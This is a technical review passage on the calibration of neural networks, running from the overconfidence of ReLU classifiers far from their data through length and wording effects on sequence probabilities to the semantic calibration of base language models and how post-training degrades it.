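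The differences between families are harder to explain. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining data could account for them. Vision transformers were better calibrated than ResNets of the same accuracy, and when Minderer and colleagues increased one ResNet's pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one fitted constant) stayed at 0.0185. They suspected the architecture, because the best-calibrated families did not use convolution, which slides filters across the image. But they compared existing families that differed in many ways, so they could not confirm this.

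Training choices can also make a network underconfident. One family in the study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, gave probabilities that were clearly too low, and it was the only one trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes. With two classes, the training loss is then lowest at a margin of about 2.2, so the margin stops growing there. If the network is right 97 percent of the time, its confidence of 0.9 is too low.

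Researchers have since found underconfidence in other accurate models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on ImageNet and found that the three newest, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 percent of the images correctly, compared with 81.8 percent for a vision transformer, but its ECE was higher, at 0.094 against 0.038. Blurring or otherwise corrupting the images caused the three models to make more mistakes but lowered their ECE. Corruption generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offset some of their underconfidence.

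They did not isolate the cause, which could be the architecture, the pretraining data, or training methods such as label smoothing and adding altered copies of images. Their medical experiments suggest that training matters a great deal. They fine-tuned four of the architectures on four sets of medical images, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound scans to 109,309 scans of the retina. Here the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, the opposite of what Minderer and colleagues had seen on ImageNet. They tested corrupted images in only one set, photographs of skin lesions, and there calibration error rose along with classification error in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Nobody can therefore infer from a network's age, size or architecture whether its probabilities are too high or too low. Finding out requires measuring calibration on data from the intended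 use.

### High confidence far from the data

A network calibrated on its test data can still be badly overconfident on other inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that this is almost unavoidable for one large class of networks. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Many image classifiers consist of such units and weighted sums.

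The patients from the previous section provide a small example. Half of those with a low (x = −1) or high (x = 1) body temperature were seriously ill, but only 10 percent of those with a normal one (x = 0). A network with two ReLUs can represent this. One computes max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x), and their sum is the absolute value of x. The log-odds of illness can then be

$$z = -2.2 + 2.2\,|x|$$

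This gives a probability of 0.10 for normal temperatures and 0.50 for low and high ones, so the network is perfectly calibrated on patients like those in the training data. But at x = 2 the probability is 0.90, and at x = 3 it is 0.99. If a broken thermometer returned a value of 10, the network would give a probability of illness above 0.99999999. Nothing in the training data supports these probabilities. They keep rising because, for positive x, the network is the straight line −2.2 + 2.2x.

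The general proof follows the same idea. In any part of the input space where the same ReLUs are active, the whole network reduces to one linear function plus a constant. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so there are finitely many such regions, and each of them is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves a region never enters it again. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards along a straight line, and since it can't return to a region it has left, it must eventually stay in one region for good. There the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. With two classes, the probability of the first is

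$$p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + a_1 - a_2\bigr)$$

As α grows, the first term outweighs the constants, and p approaches 1 or 0. With more than two classes, the class with the largest v_k · x gets a probability close to 1. The only exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly, and regions where two classes have identical weights, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because if the logits are divided by a constant, the network still reaches the same high confidence at a larger α.

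This argument also applies to a linear classifier. Its whole input space is one region, so its probabilities approach 0 or 1 as the input moves farther in almost any direction. If the film-review classifier counts words, it gives a text that repeats "moving" ten times log-odds of 12, or a probability of 0.999994 of being a positive review. A ReLU network has the same problem because it is linear far from the data.

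Some networks that are more thoroughly nonlinear do not have this problem. A radial basis function network compares an input with each training example $x_l$ and computes its logits from the distances:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

Far from all training examples, every term shrinks towards zero, so all the logits do too, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the coefficients $\alpha_{kl}$ of any two classes. All probabilities are within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

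$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

For two classes with γ = 1 and A = 10, both probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51 at any distance above 2.5. Such a network can still be overconfident near its training data, but its confidence disappears where it has no data.

### How far the theorem applies to real inputs

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. A faulty sensor or a word count can come close to this, but image pixels have a minimum and maximum value, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to image classifiers. To test whether it still matters for them, Hein and colleagues generated random noise images and multiplied the pixel values until the classifier was 99.9 percent confident. A typical noise image needed a factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The resulting inputs were no longer valid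 images, but when the researchers cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95 percent confident on almost all of them.

Confidence fell on ordinary unfamiliar images but remained high. The CIFAR-10 network, which classifies animals and vehicles, averaged 0.95 confidence on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, for which none of its ten possible answers could be right.

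Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that confidence often falls much further. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits or sketches of objects that had appeared as photographs in training. The predictions tended to drift towards the one a model would make without access to the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, or 0.1 each for ten equally common classes. Unfamiliar inputs matched the patterns in the weights less well, so the activations shrank from layer to layer. The constants in each layer then determined most of the output, and they roughly encoded the class shares.

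This is compatible with the theorem, which applies as an input's size grows without bound, because a rotated digit is about as large as an upright one. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to mislead the network. Even where confidence falls, it may fall too slowly. Most models that Minderer and colleagues tested became more overconfident as the images became less familiar, because accuracy dropped faster than confidence.

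The theorem also doesn't cover networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations for each input to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proved, in a standard theoretical model of trained networks, that a single such layer keeps the outputs bounded however far the input is from the training data. Bounded logits prevent the probability from getting arbitrarily close to 1, but it may still be much too high.

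### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem through training. Half of the images in each training step were noise, made by blurring either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled. A term in the loss penalised the highest class probability the network gave each noise image. A stronger version first searched for the slight change to each noise image that made the network most confident, then penalised that confidence.

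Average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks on five kinds of image was as follows. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.10.

| Test images | Normal training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

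The stronger method did not harm accuracy. Its error rate was 8.4 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for normal training. It reduced confidence on noise to the minimum and also lowered confidence on house numbers, which the network had never seen in training. It did not improve the results on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but show other objects. This is a serious gap because, in practice, unfamiliar inputs are more likely to resemble the training data than to look like noise.

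The theorem still holds for these networks because they still use ReLUs. For the CIFAR-10 network with the stronger training, a typical noise image had to be scaled by a factor of 45, instead of 8.1, to reach 99.9 percent confidence. For the CIFAR-100 network, the factor stayed at 9.9.

### What nonlinearity contributes

Nonlinearity, which Dong and colleagues gave as one reason output probability fails in neural networks, contributes to overconfidence but isn't necessary for it. It lets a network learn features that separate almost any training set, and once the classes are separated, larger logits keep reducing the cross-entropy loss. But logistic regression can also be overconfident, even when the data follow exactly the form it assumes, and any linear classifier becomes nearly certain far from its data.

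Nonlinear models are not always overconfident. The small networks of 2005 produced reliable probabilities, ConvNeXt is underconfident on ImageNet, and a radial basis function network assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from its training data.

Even a nonlinear model with more weights than it needs can be calibrated. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training changes only the second. It compares the usual method, which settles on one set of weights, with one that averages the predictions of many sets, giving more influence to sets that are more plausible given the training data. The averaged predictions stayed well calibrated in this setting even with a very large number of weights, although they were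 wrong somewhat more often than those of the best single set. So a large network's overconfidence depends on how its developers fit and use the weights, as well as on how many there are.

Overfitting, the other reason Dong and colleagues give, has much better support. It explains why the ResNet's test loss rises on CIFAR-100, why weight decay helps, and why linear models trained on too little data are overconfident.

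## What goes wrong when the output is a sequence

The parser that Dong and colleagues tested writes its answer one token at a time, so its output probability is a product of many softmax probabilities. Overfitting can distort each of them. But even if every token's probability is accurate, the product is often a poor confidence score, because it also depends on the length of the output and the number of other ways to word the same answer. A linear model that generated text would have the same problem.

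### Length

Suppose a model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.99, and this is accurate because the reference text continues with that token in 99 of 100 such cases. The probability of the whole sequence is then 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, for an output of 20 tokens, and about 0.37 for an output of 100 tokens.

Whether 0.37 is a sensible confidence depends on the task. If only one string counts as correct, as when a program compares a database query with a reference character by character, one wrong token makes the whole output wrong, so 0.37 is the right confidence. A 100-token translation can differ from the reference in several places and still be good, so 0.37 is probably far too low.

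### Four summaries of the token probabilities

Most attempts to get a better score from the same token probabilities use one of four summaries. The log probability is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. It ranks outputs exactly as the sequence probability does, but avoids numbers too small for a computer to store. The length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

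$$\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Bigr)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t\Bigr)$$

and its reciprocal is the perplexity. A third option is to take the lowest token probability and ignore the rest. The fourth, average entropy, also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. At each position the entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Where only the K most probable tokens are available, *Functional Entropy* (2026), a paper on AI-written code, computes the entropy H over those and rescales it to 1 − H/log K, so that high values mean high confidence.

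The following table applies the summaries to four invented outputs. The entropy is calculated as if one other token had all the remaining probability at each position.

| Token probabilities | Log probability | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | Lowest | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
| 100 at 0.99 | −1.01 | 0.37 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
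| 19 at 0.999, one at 0.5 | −0.71 | 0.49 | 0.965 | 0.50 | 0.042 |
| 99 at 0.999, one at 0.5 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 0.992 | 0.50 | 0.015 |

The last two outputs each contain a token with a probability of only 0.5. If that token is a minus sign or the name of a drug, the whole output is as doubtful as the token. Averaging hides this doubt. The length-normalised probability is still 0.965 for the 20-token output, and for the 100-token output it is 0.992, higher than for the outputs without a doubtful token. Average entropy is worse, since it makes both outputs with a doubtful token look more certain than both outputs without one. It also ignores which token the model picked. If one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is the same whichever one the model samples.

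The coin toss lowers the sequence probability, but 100 tokens at 0.99 lower it further. The lowest token probability identifies the two outputs with a coin toss, but it doesn't reflect how small doubts add up, so it is the same for 20 tokens at 0.99 as for 100.

Niehues and Pham (2019), in *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used the lowest token probability in each output as a confidence score for a German–English translation system. They collected annotations of mistranslated words for 1,177 sentence pairs, and 40 percent of the sentences contained at least one. The lowest-scoring tenth of the sentences included 17.7 percent of the faulty ones, about halfway between the 10 percent expected from random selection and the 25 percent a perfect score would find. The tenth ranked lowest by BEER, an automatic quality measure that compares each output with a reference translation,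 included only 10.4 percent.

The lowest token probability also depends on length, because a longer output has more chances to include an unlikely token. If one token in a hundred has a probability below 0.5, and such tokens occur independently, 18 percent of 20-token outputs and 63 percent of 100-token outputs contain at least one.

### Correcting for length

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how strongly these scores depend on length in real outputs. They had the language model Llama 3.1 8B translate sentences, summarise news articles and solve school maths problems, then fitted a straight line to each score as a function of length. Longer translations had clearly lower sequence probabilities, although three automatic measures of translation quality hardly changed with length. Perplexity and average entropy had a weaker bias in the opposite direction,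 making longer outputs look more certain. For Czech–English translation, with length and scores normalised, uncertainty rose with length at a slope of 0.47 when measured by sequence probability, and fell at slopes of 0.07 for perplexity and 0.08 for entropy. One possible reason for the fall is dilution of the kind shown in the table.

Their correction subtracts the fitted line from the score. If u(y) is the uncertainty of output y and |y| its length, the corrected score is

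$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha\,|y| + \beta)$$

with α and β fitted on earlier outputs, which need no labels. This would go too far where length is a real sign of trouble. On the maths problems, accuracy fell as the solutions got longer, presumably because harder problems take more steps. For such tasks Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, to quality as a function of length, and add that trend back in. This requires some outputs with known quality.

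They judged the scores by how much the average quality of the outputs improves as a user discards the most uncertain ones, on a scale where 0 is random discarding and 1 is perfect. In translation, with quality measured by the automatic metric COMET, the correction raised the result by an average of 0.09 for sequence probability, 0.08 for entropy and 0.05 for perplexity. On the maths problems, it helped perplexity and entropy by about as much but did not help sequence probability. Sequence probability falls with length, which is a flaw in translation but seems to be useful information about a maths solution. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found that length can also bias the automatic measures used to decide whether an answer is right.

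The corrected score is the distance from a fitted line, so it is no longer a probability. It can improve the ranking of outputs, but converting it to calibrated probabilities requires labelled data.

### One answer in many wordings

A model splits the probability of a single answer between wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and the splitting gets much worse in longer outputs. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and at ten of them two wordings are equally good. The model gives each wording a probability of 0.5, which is accurate if writers choose each half the time, and gives the other ten tokens a probability of 1. The sentence then has 1,024 versions, all correct, each with a sequence probability of about 0.001.

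None of the four summaries solves this, because token probabilities don't distinguish doubt about the wording from doubt about the content. The length-normalised probability is 0.71, the lowest token probability is 0.5, and the average entropy is high. All of these would be the same if the model were guessing between two facts at each of the ten positions.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described how this affects multiple-choice tests in which a language model picks the option with the highest probability. If "computer" is the right option, any probability the model gives to "PC" doesn't count towards it, because "PC" is not on the list. They compensate by reweighting each option according to how likely it is in that kind of task before the model sees the particular question.

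Losing probability to unlisted synonyms doesn't always change which answer the model chooses. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that it can't if the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "computer" has 0.55, "typewriter" has 0.20 and unlisted strings share 0.25, "computer" would still win even if all of the 0.25 belonged to synonyms of "typewriter". But 0.55 could be much too low as a confidence score, since the true total for "computer" might be as high as 0.80.

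Multiple-choice questions have a fixed list of options, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that open-ended generation has no single target sequence whose probability one could measure. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes token probabilities as "lexical confidence" and proposes grouping sampled answers by meaning and giving each meaning a probability.

### Which tokens to count

A language model that reasons before it answers produces hundreds of tokens, of which only the last few state the answer. Ma and colleagues tested five open language models on three sets of maths problems, and in all 15 combinations the mean token probability over the whole response had a lower ECE than the mean over the answer tokens alone. Answer tokens tend to get probabilities near 1 even when they follow from a mistake in the reasoning. For example, Llama 3.2 3B got 26 percent of the hardest set right,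 and its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.725, close to the 0.742 that would result from giving every answer a score of 1.

Each part of the reasoning carried only a little of the useful signal. When Ma and colleagues plotted a moving average of the token probabilities, correct and incorrect responses looked the same at first, since many began with similar phrases, and then gradually diverged. On the hardest problems, the geometric mean had a lower ECE than the ordinary mean for all five models. The geometric mean is more sensitive to single unlikely tokens, so some of those tokens probably marked real mistakes.

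Still, a mean over tokens does not estimate the chance that the answer is correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary mean over the whole response had an ECE of 0.053 on a set where the model got 82 percent right, but 0.457 on the hardest set, where it got 35 percent right. Most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict, so the mean stays high, and it looks calibrated when accuracy is also high.

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, 2026) found a similar illusion in a test of factual knowledge. For each of 7,731 facts, they computed the log probability of a statement with each possible answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and applied a softmax to these values. Averaging the token log probabilities gave a lower calibration error than summing them, but also clearly lower accuracy. Calibration appeared better partly because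 the averages were so close together that the softmax gave every answer a low probability. With averaging, the model OPT-1.3b was never more than 50 percent confident. Its low confidence matched its low accuracy, but a more accurate model with the same confidence would be poorly calibrated.

Changing the wording of the statement helped more. Kissling and colleagues phrased each fact in five ways and averaged the confidence in the chosen answer, counting zero for any phrasing that led to a different answer. If three of the five phrasings give the chosen answer with confidence 0.8 each, the score is 0.48. For OPT-6.7b, this lowered the calibration error from 0.154 to 0.024, measured using bins containing equal numbers of predictions. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers and takes five times as much computation.

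Other researchers try to select or weight the tokens that matter most. One method, UQAC, uses the model's attention weights to trace which reasoning tokens the answer depends on, and multiplies only their probabilities. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, examined why this improves calibration. They kept the selected tokens but replaced all their probabilities with one constant for each model and dataset, so that the score depended only on how many tokens were selected. Calibration improved in most cases. The benefit of selecting tokens therefore seems to come largely from how many are selected, which is a kind of length effect.

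Li and colleagues then built a score on counting alone. They run a second, smaller model over the same response and count the positions where the two models' distributions for the next token differ by more than a set threshold. Confidence starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.09 for each such position until it reaches 0.05. Over eight models and four sets of maths problems, this score had an average ECE of 13 percent, compared with 33 to 42 percent for three averages over the whole response. (These figures come from repeated subsampling, so they are not comparable with those of Ma and colleagues.) The averages ranked responses about as well as the count did, with an AUROC of 0.73 or 0.74 compared with 0.75, but their values were much too high.

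### When the token probabilities are wrong

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, checked the calibration of token probabilities. They tested five recurrent networks and one Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. All six were among the best translation models at the time. At each position, they gave the model the true preceding words and compared its prediction with the next word of the reference translation. This is easier than real use, where a model must continue from its own words, including its mistakes. It also matches the training conditions, so Kumar and Sarawagi had expected good calibration.

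Kumar and Sarawagi used a version of expected calibration error that covers every token in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability, instead of only the most likely one. It ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 percent across their models. In the worst model, which translated English into Vietnamese, predictions in the highest-confidence bin had an average confidence of 0.98 but an accuracy of 0.82. Such errors compound over a sequence, since multiplying 0.98 over 20 tokens gives 0.67, while multiplying 0.82 gives 0.02. All five recurrent models were overconfident. The Transformer was slightly underconfident, which Kumar and Sarawagi attributed to label smoothing. A convolutional English–French model looked well calibrated in a first check, and they could not explain the difference.

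Calibration was worst for the end-of-sequence marker, the token a model produces to stop writing. When one English–German model predicted the marker with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, that prediction was right only 60 percent of the time. Recurrent models tended to overestimate the marker's probability, while the Transformer tended to underestimate it. Kumar and Sarawagi suspected that the models take too little account of how much of the input they have already translated (coverage).

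A second cause was attention, which determines how much each input word contributes to the next output word. The network averages the input words by their attention weights, and the output distribution then does not reflect whether those weights were concentrated on one word or spread over many. In the English–Vietnamese model, the ECE was 9.0 percent where attention was concentrated and 13.0 percent where it was spread out. Most of the other recurrent models had a smaller gap in the same direction. In one German–English model, the pattern held only among predictions with a probability above 0.8.

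Errors also ran through the whole vocabulary. The recurrent models overestimated likely tokens and underestimated unlikely ones, while the Transformer did the opposite.

### A temperature that varies

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same constant, so it can't correct one token upwards and another downwards. Kumar and Sarawagi replaced the constant with a value that depends on the situation. Their first step corrects only the score ℓ of the end marker:

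$$\ell' = \ell + \log \sigma\bigl(w_1 (c_t - w_2)\bigr)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, $c_t$ is the share of input words that have received enough attention by step t, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are fitted constants. The added term is always negative, and strongly so when much of the input is still untranslated, which makes stopping early less likely. The second step multiplies each token's score by

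$$\frac{1}{T} = g(a_t)\, h(\ell')$$

where $a_t$ is the entropy of the attention weights and g and h are very small neural networks. They fitted all of this by log loss on 2,000 examples, without changing the translation model.

The variable temperature lowered the ECE of the English–Vietnamese model from 9.8 to 3.5 percent and that of the Transformer from 2.9 to 1.7 percent. A single constant temperature did nearly as well on the English–Vietnamese model, at 3.8 percent, but raised the Transformer's ECE to 5.4 percent.

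Although temperature scaling never changes a classifier's answer, it can change a translation model's output, because these models usually look for a probable output with beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. In an example from Kumar and Sarawagi, the correct output is "That's awesome". The model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "It's" 0.4, though the accurate values are 0.7 and 0.3. Its probabilities for the second words are accurate, at 0.6 for "awesome" after "That's" and 0.91 for "ok" after "It's". Its total for "It's ok" is 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364, just above 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for "That's awesome". With accurate first-word probabilities, the totals would be 0.273 for "It's ok" and 0.42 for "That's awesome". An error of 0.1 in the first word's probability changes the output, even though the model ranked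 the first words correctly.

A search that keeps only one partial output would have chosen "That's" and got the right answer, while a more thorough search finds the wrong one. This fits a puzzling earlier finding that translations get worse as the beam gets wider. The variable temperature reduced this effect in five of the six models. In the English–Vietnamese model, widening the beam from 10 to 80 lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, by 0.7 points without the variable temperature and by 0.4 points with it. At the normal beam width, the variable temperature changed BLEU by between −0.1 and +0.4 points, so it improved the probabilities more than the translations.

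### When the most probable output is empty

Beam search doesn't examine every possible output, so nobody knew what a translation model's most probable output was. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute it. Each added token lowers the sequence probability, so a search can abandon any partial output as soon as it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used this method to translate 2,169 English sentences into German with a Transformer.

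For 51.8 percent of the sentences, and almost all of those longer than 40 tokens, the model's most probable output was the empty string, meaning no translation at all. Ordinary beam search with a width of 10 never returned an empty translation and reached a BLEU score of 30.3, while exact search scored 2.1. Beam search worked well because it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7 percent of the sentences. With a larger and more accurate Transformer, the empty string was still the most probable output for 25.8 percent.

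Tiny errors can cause this result. An empty translation needs only one token, the end marker. A good translation might have 40 tokens with an average probability of 0.8, which is below 1 mostly because there are many ways to word the translation. Its sequence probability is then 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 1 in 5,000 as the first token, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. A few faulty examples in the training data could cause an error of that size, and it would hardly affect the result of a calibration test.

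Stahlberg and Byrne also tried requiring each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, but the most probable outputs then clustered not far above that limit. Dividing the log probability by the length removed the bias towards short outputs, but exact search then scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, still below the 37.0 of plain beam search. So a higher length-normalised score did not reliably mean a better translation either.

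This complicates the proposal in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024), which defends sequence probability without correcting for length. It starts from proper scoring rules, such as the log loss and the Brier score, which reward accurate probabilities, and derives the negative log probability of the most likely output as a measure of uncertainty. The derivation requires the single most likely output, which takes a lot of computation to find. In the models that Stahlberg and Byrne tested, that output was often an empty string, which users never see. Its probability would still indicate how widely the model spreads probability over different strings, but for a long sentence that spread depends largely on length and wording.

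## When language models' probabilities can be trusted

Base language models, trained only to predict text, are highly nonlinear and often have billions of weights, yet their token probabilities are often well calibrated. This is easiest to see on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token, such as "B", so length and wording don't matter. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and found an average ECE of about 0.06. If nonlinearity were enough to make output probabilities unreliable, these models should have done much worse.

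Confidence is harder to measure on open-ended questions because the model splits an answer's probability among many wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are often calibrated on these questions too, if one measures their confidence in an answer's meaning instead of its exact wording.

### Measuring confidence in a meaning

They ask the model the same question 50 times, group the answers by meaning, and take the most common meaning as the model's answer. The semantic confidence is the share of samples with that meaning. If 35 of 50 samples name Paris in some wording, 10 name Rome and 5 name Berlin, the answer is Paris and the semantic confidence is 0.70. The samples must come from the model's unaltered distribution (temperature 1), because the share is meant to estimate the total probability of all strings that mean "Paris". With 50 samples the estimate is fairly rough.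 If the total probability is 0.70, the share will usually fall between 0.57 and 0.83.

For maths problems, a program can extract and compare the final answers. For other questions, Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer and to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

### Why predicting text can produce calibration

Nobody trains a base model to have accurate semantic confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that it arises because a simple change would lower a miscalibrated model's training loss. Suppose that on all questions where a model's semantic confidence is 0.70, the most common answer is right only 60 percent of the time. One could make every string with that meaning less probable, so that their total falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and the total for all other strings rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The log loss would rise by log(0.7/0.6),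 or 0.154, on the 60 percent of questions where the most common answer is right, and fall by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288, on the other 40 percent. On average, it would fall by 0.023 per question.

In general, let c be the semantic confidence for a question x. An adjustment τ assigns a number to each level of confidence and changes the probability of each string z as follows:

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ has the most common meaning} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

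In the example, τ(0.70) is −0.44. A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is locally loss-optimal if and only if its semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated. They also proved a version for nearly calibrated models.

The core of the proof resembles the calculation for logistic regression. Let a be 1 if the reference answer has the most common meaning and 0 if not. If one starts to apply an adjustment τ, the expected loss changes at the rate

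$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - a)\bigr]$$

This is the error p − y again, but the multiplier can be any function of the confidence, whereas in logistic regression it is a feature of the input. The rate is zero for every τ only if c − a averages zero at each level of confidence, which is the definition of calibration. Because the loss is convex in the strength of the adjustment, a rate of zero means the loss is already at its minimum.

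The theorem holds for any model, so it does not show that real language models are calibrated. Showing that requires two more claims, which are conjectures with partial support. The first is that training on cross-entropy finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Earlier work proved something similar for simpler cases. If a small network can represent a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments.

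The second is that these adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. A language model can only change the probability of a whole answer by changing the probabilities of its tokens, starting with the first. Suppose the model in the example can begin with "Paris", "Rome" or "It's", and still has a 70 percent chance of answering Paris after "It's". To bring the total for Paris down to 0.60, it should make "Paris" less likely by a seventh and "Rome" more likely by a third. It should leave the probability of "It's" unchanged and correct the next token instead. The right correction therefore depends on how likely each continuation is to end in the most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities given these likelihoods, but not that training would find such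 a circuit.

The model only has to estimate what its own answer will be, not which answer is correct, so testing this condition doesn't require labelled data.

### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (primary school level) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Five examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, on the maths problems, after reasoning step by step.

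Nearly all base models that answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion weights had well-calibrated probabilities. Calibration error was also unrelated to accuracy. A weak model gets many questions wrong, but its sampled answers disagree with each other about as often as they should.

One test of the proposed mechanism added a small set of trained weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. Given only a GSM8K question, the extended model had to predict the distribution of the original model's final answers. Where this prediction was accurate, the original model tended to be well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor when the original model reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model answered in sentences. These results support the conjecture, though the test covers only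 one family of models and one set of questions.

The theory also suggests why base models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models watch the validation loss closely and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often train past that point to improve accuracy. A simple change, making all the classifier's predictions less confident, would then reduce its loss on new images.

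This kind of calibration requires questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because a model that predicts text well will repeat those misconceptions consistently across its samples.

### Why step-by-step reasoning breaks the mechanism

When the same base models reasoned before answering, they became underconfident on both sets of maths problems. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to a problem. Thirty reach the correct answer, 42, and the other 20 contain slips that lead to various other numbers. The semantic confidence is 30/50, or 0.60. But slips rarely lead to the same wrong number, so the most common answer is right on almost every problem of this kind, and the confidence should be close to 1.

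By the theorem, the model could lower its loss by making solutions that end in 42 more likely. But it would have to do this from the first token, before working out that the answer is 42. Reasoning is useful because it produces answers the model couldn't have given immediately, which is also why the model can't predict the distribution of its answers in advance. Base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the difficulty isn't mathematics itself.

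### What post-training does

Most people use language models that have had post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training can harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite that report as evidence that instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) and reinforcement learning from human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

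Post-trained models also receive their input in a different form, a chat template, which marks each part of the text as the user's or the assistant's. To separate the two effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of their six models with and without the template. These are the averages on MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, no template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
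| Instruction-tuned, with template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

They report that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 (both written as "percent"), more than tripling the ECE. The template added another 2.7 points. The increase varied widely between models. With the template, the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.057 to 0.109, and that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.421. These values cover the probabilities of all four options for each question, so they are not comparable with an ECE computed only on the chosen answer.

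In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, many instruction-tuned models were overconfident on open-ended questions too. But on GSM8K, instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident, like the base models.

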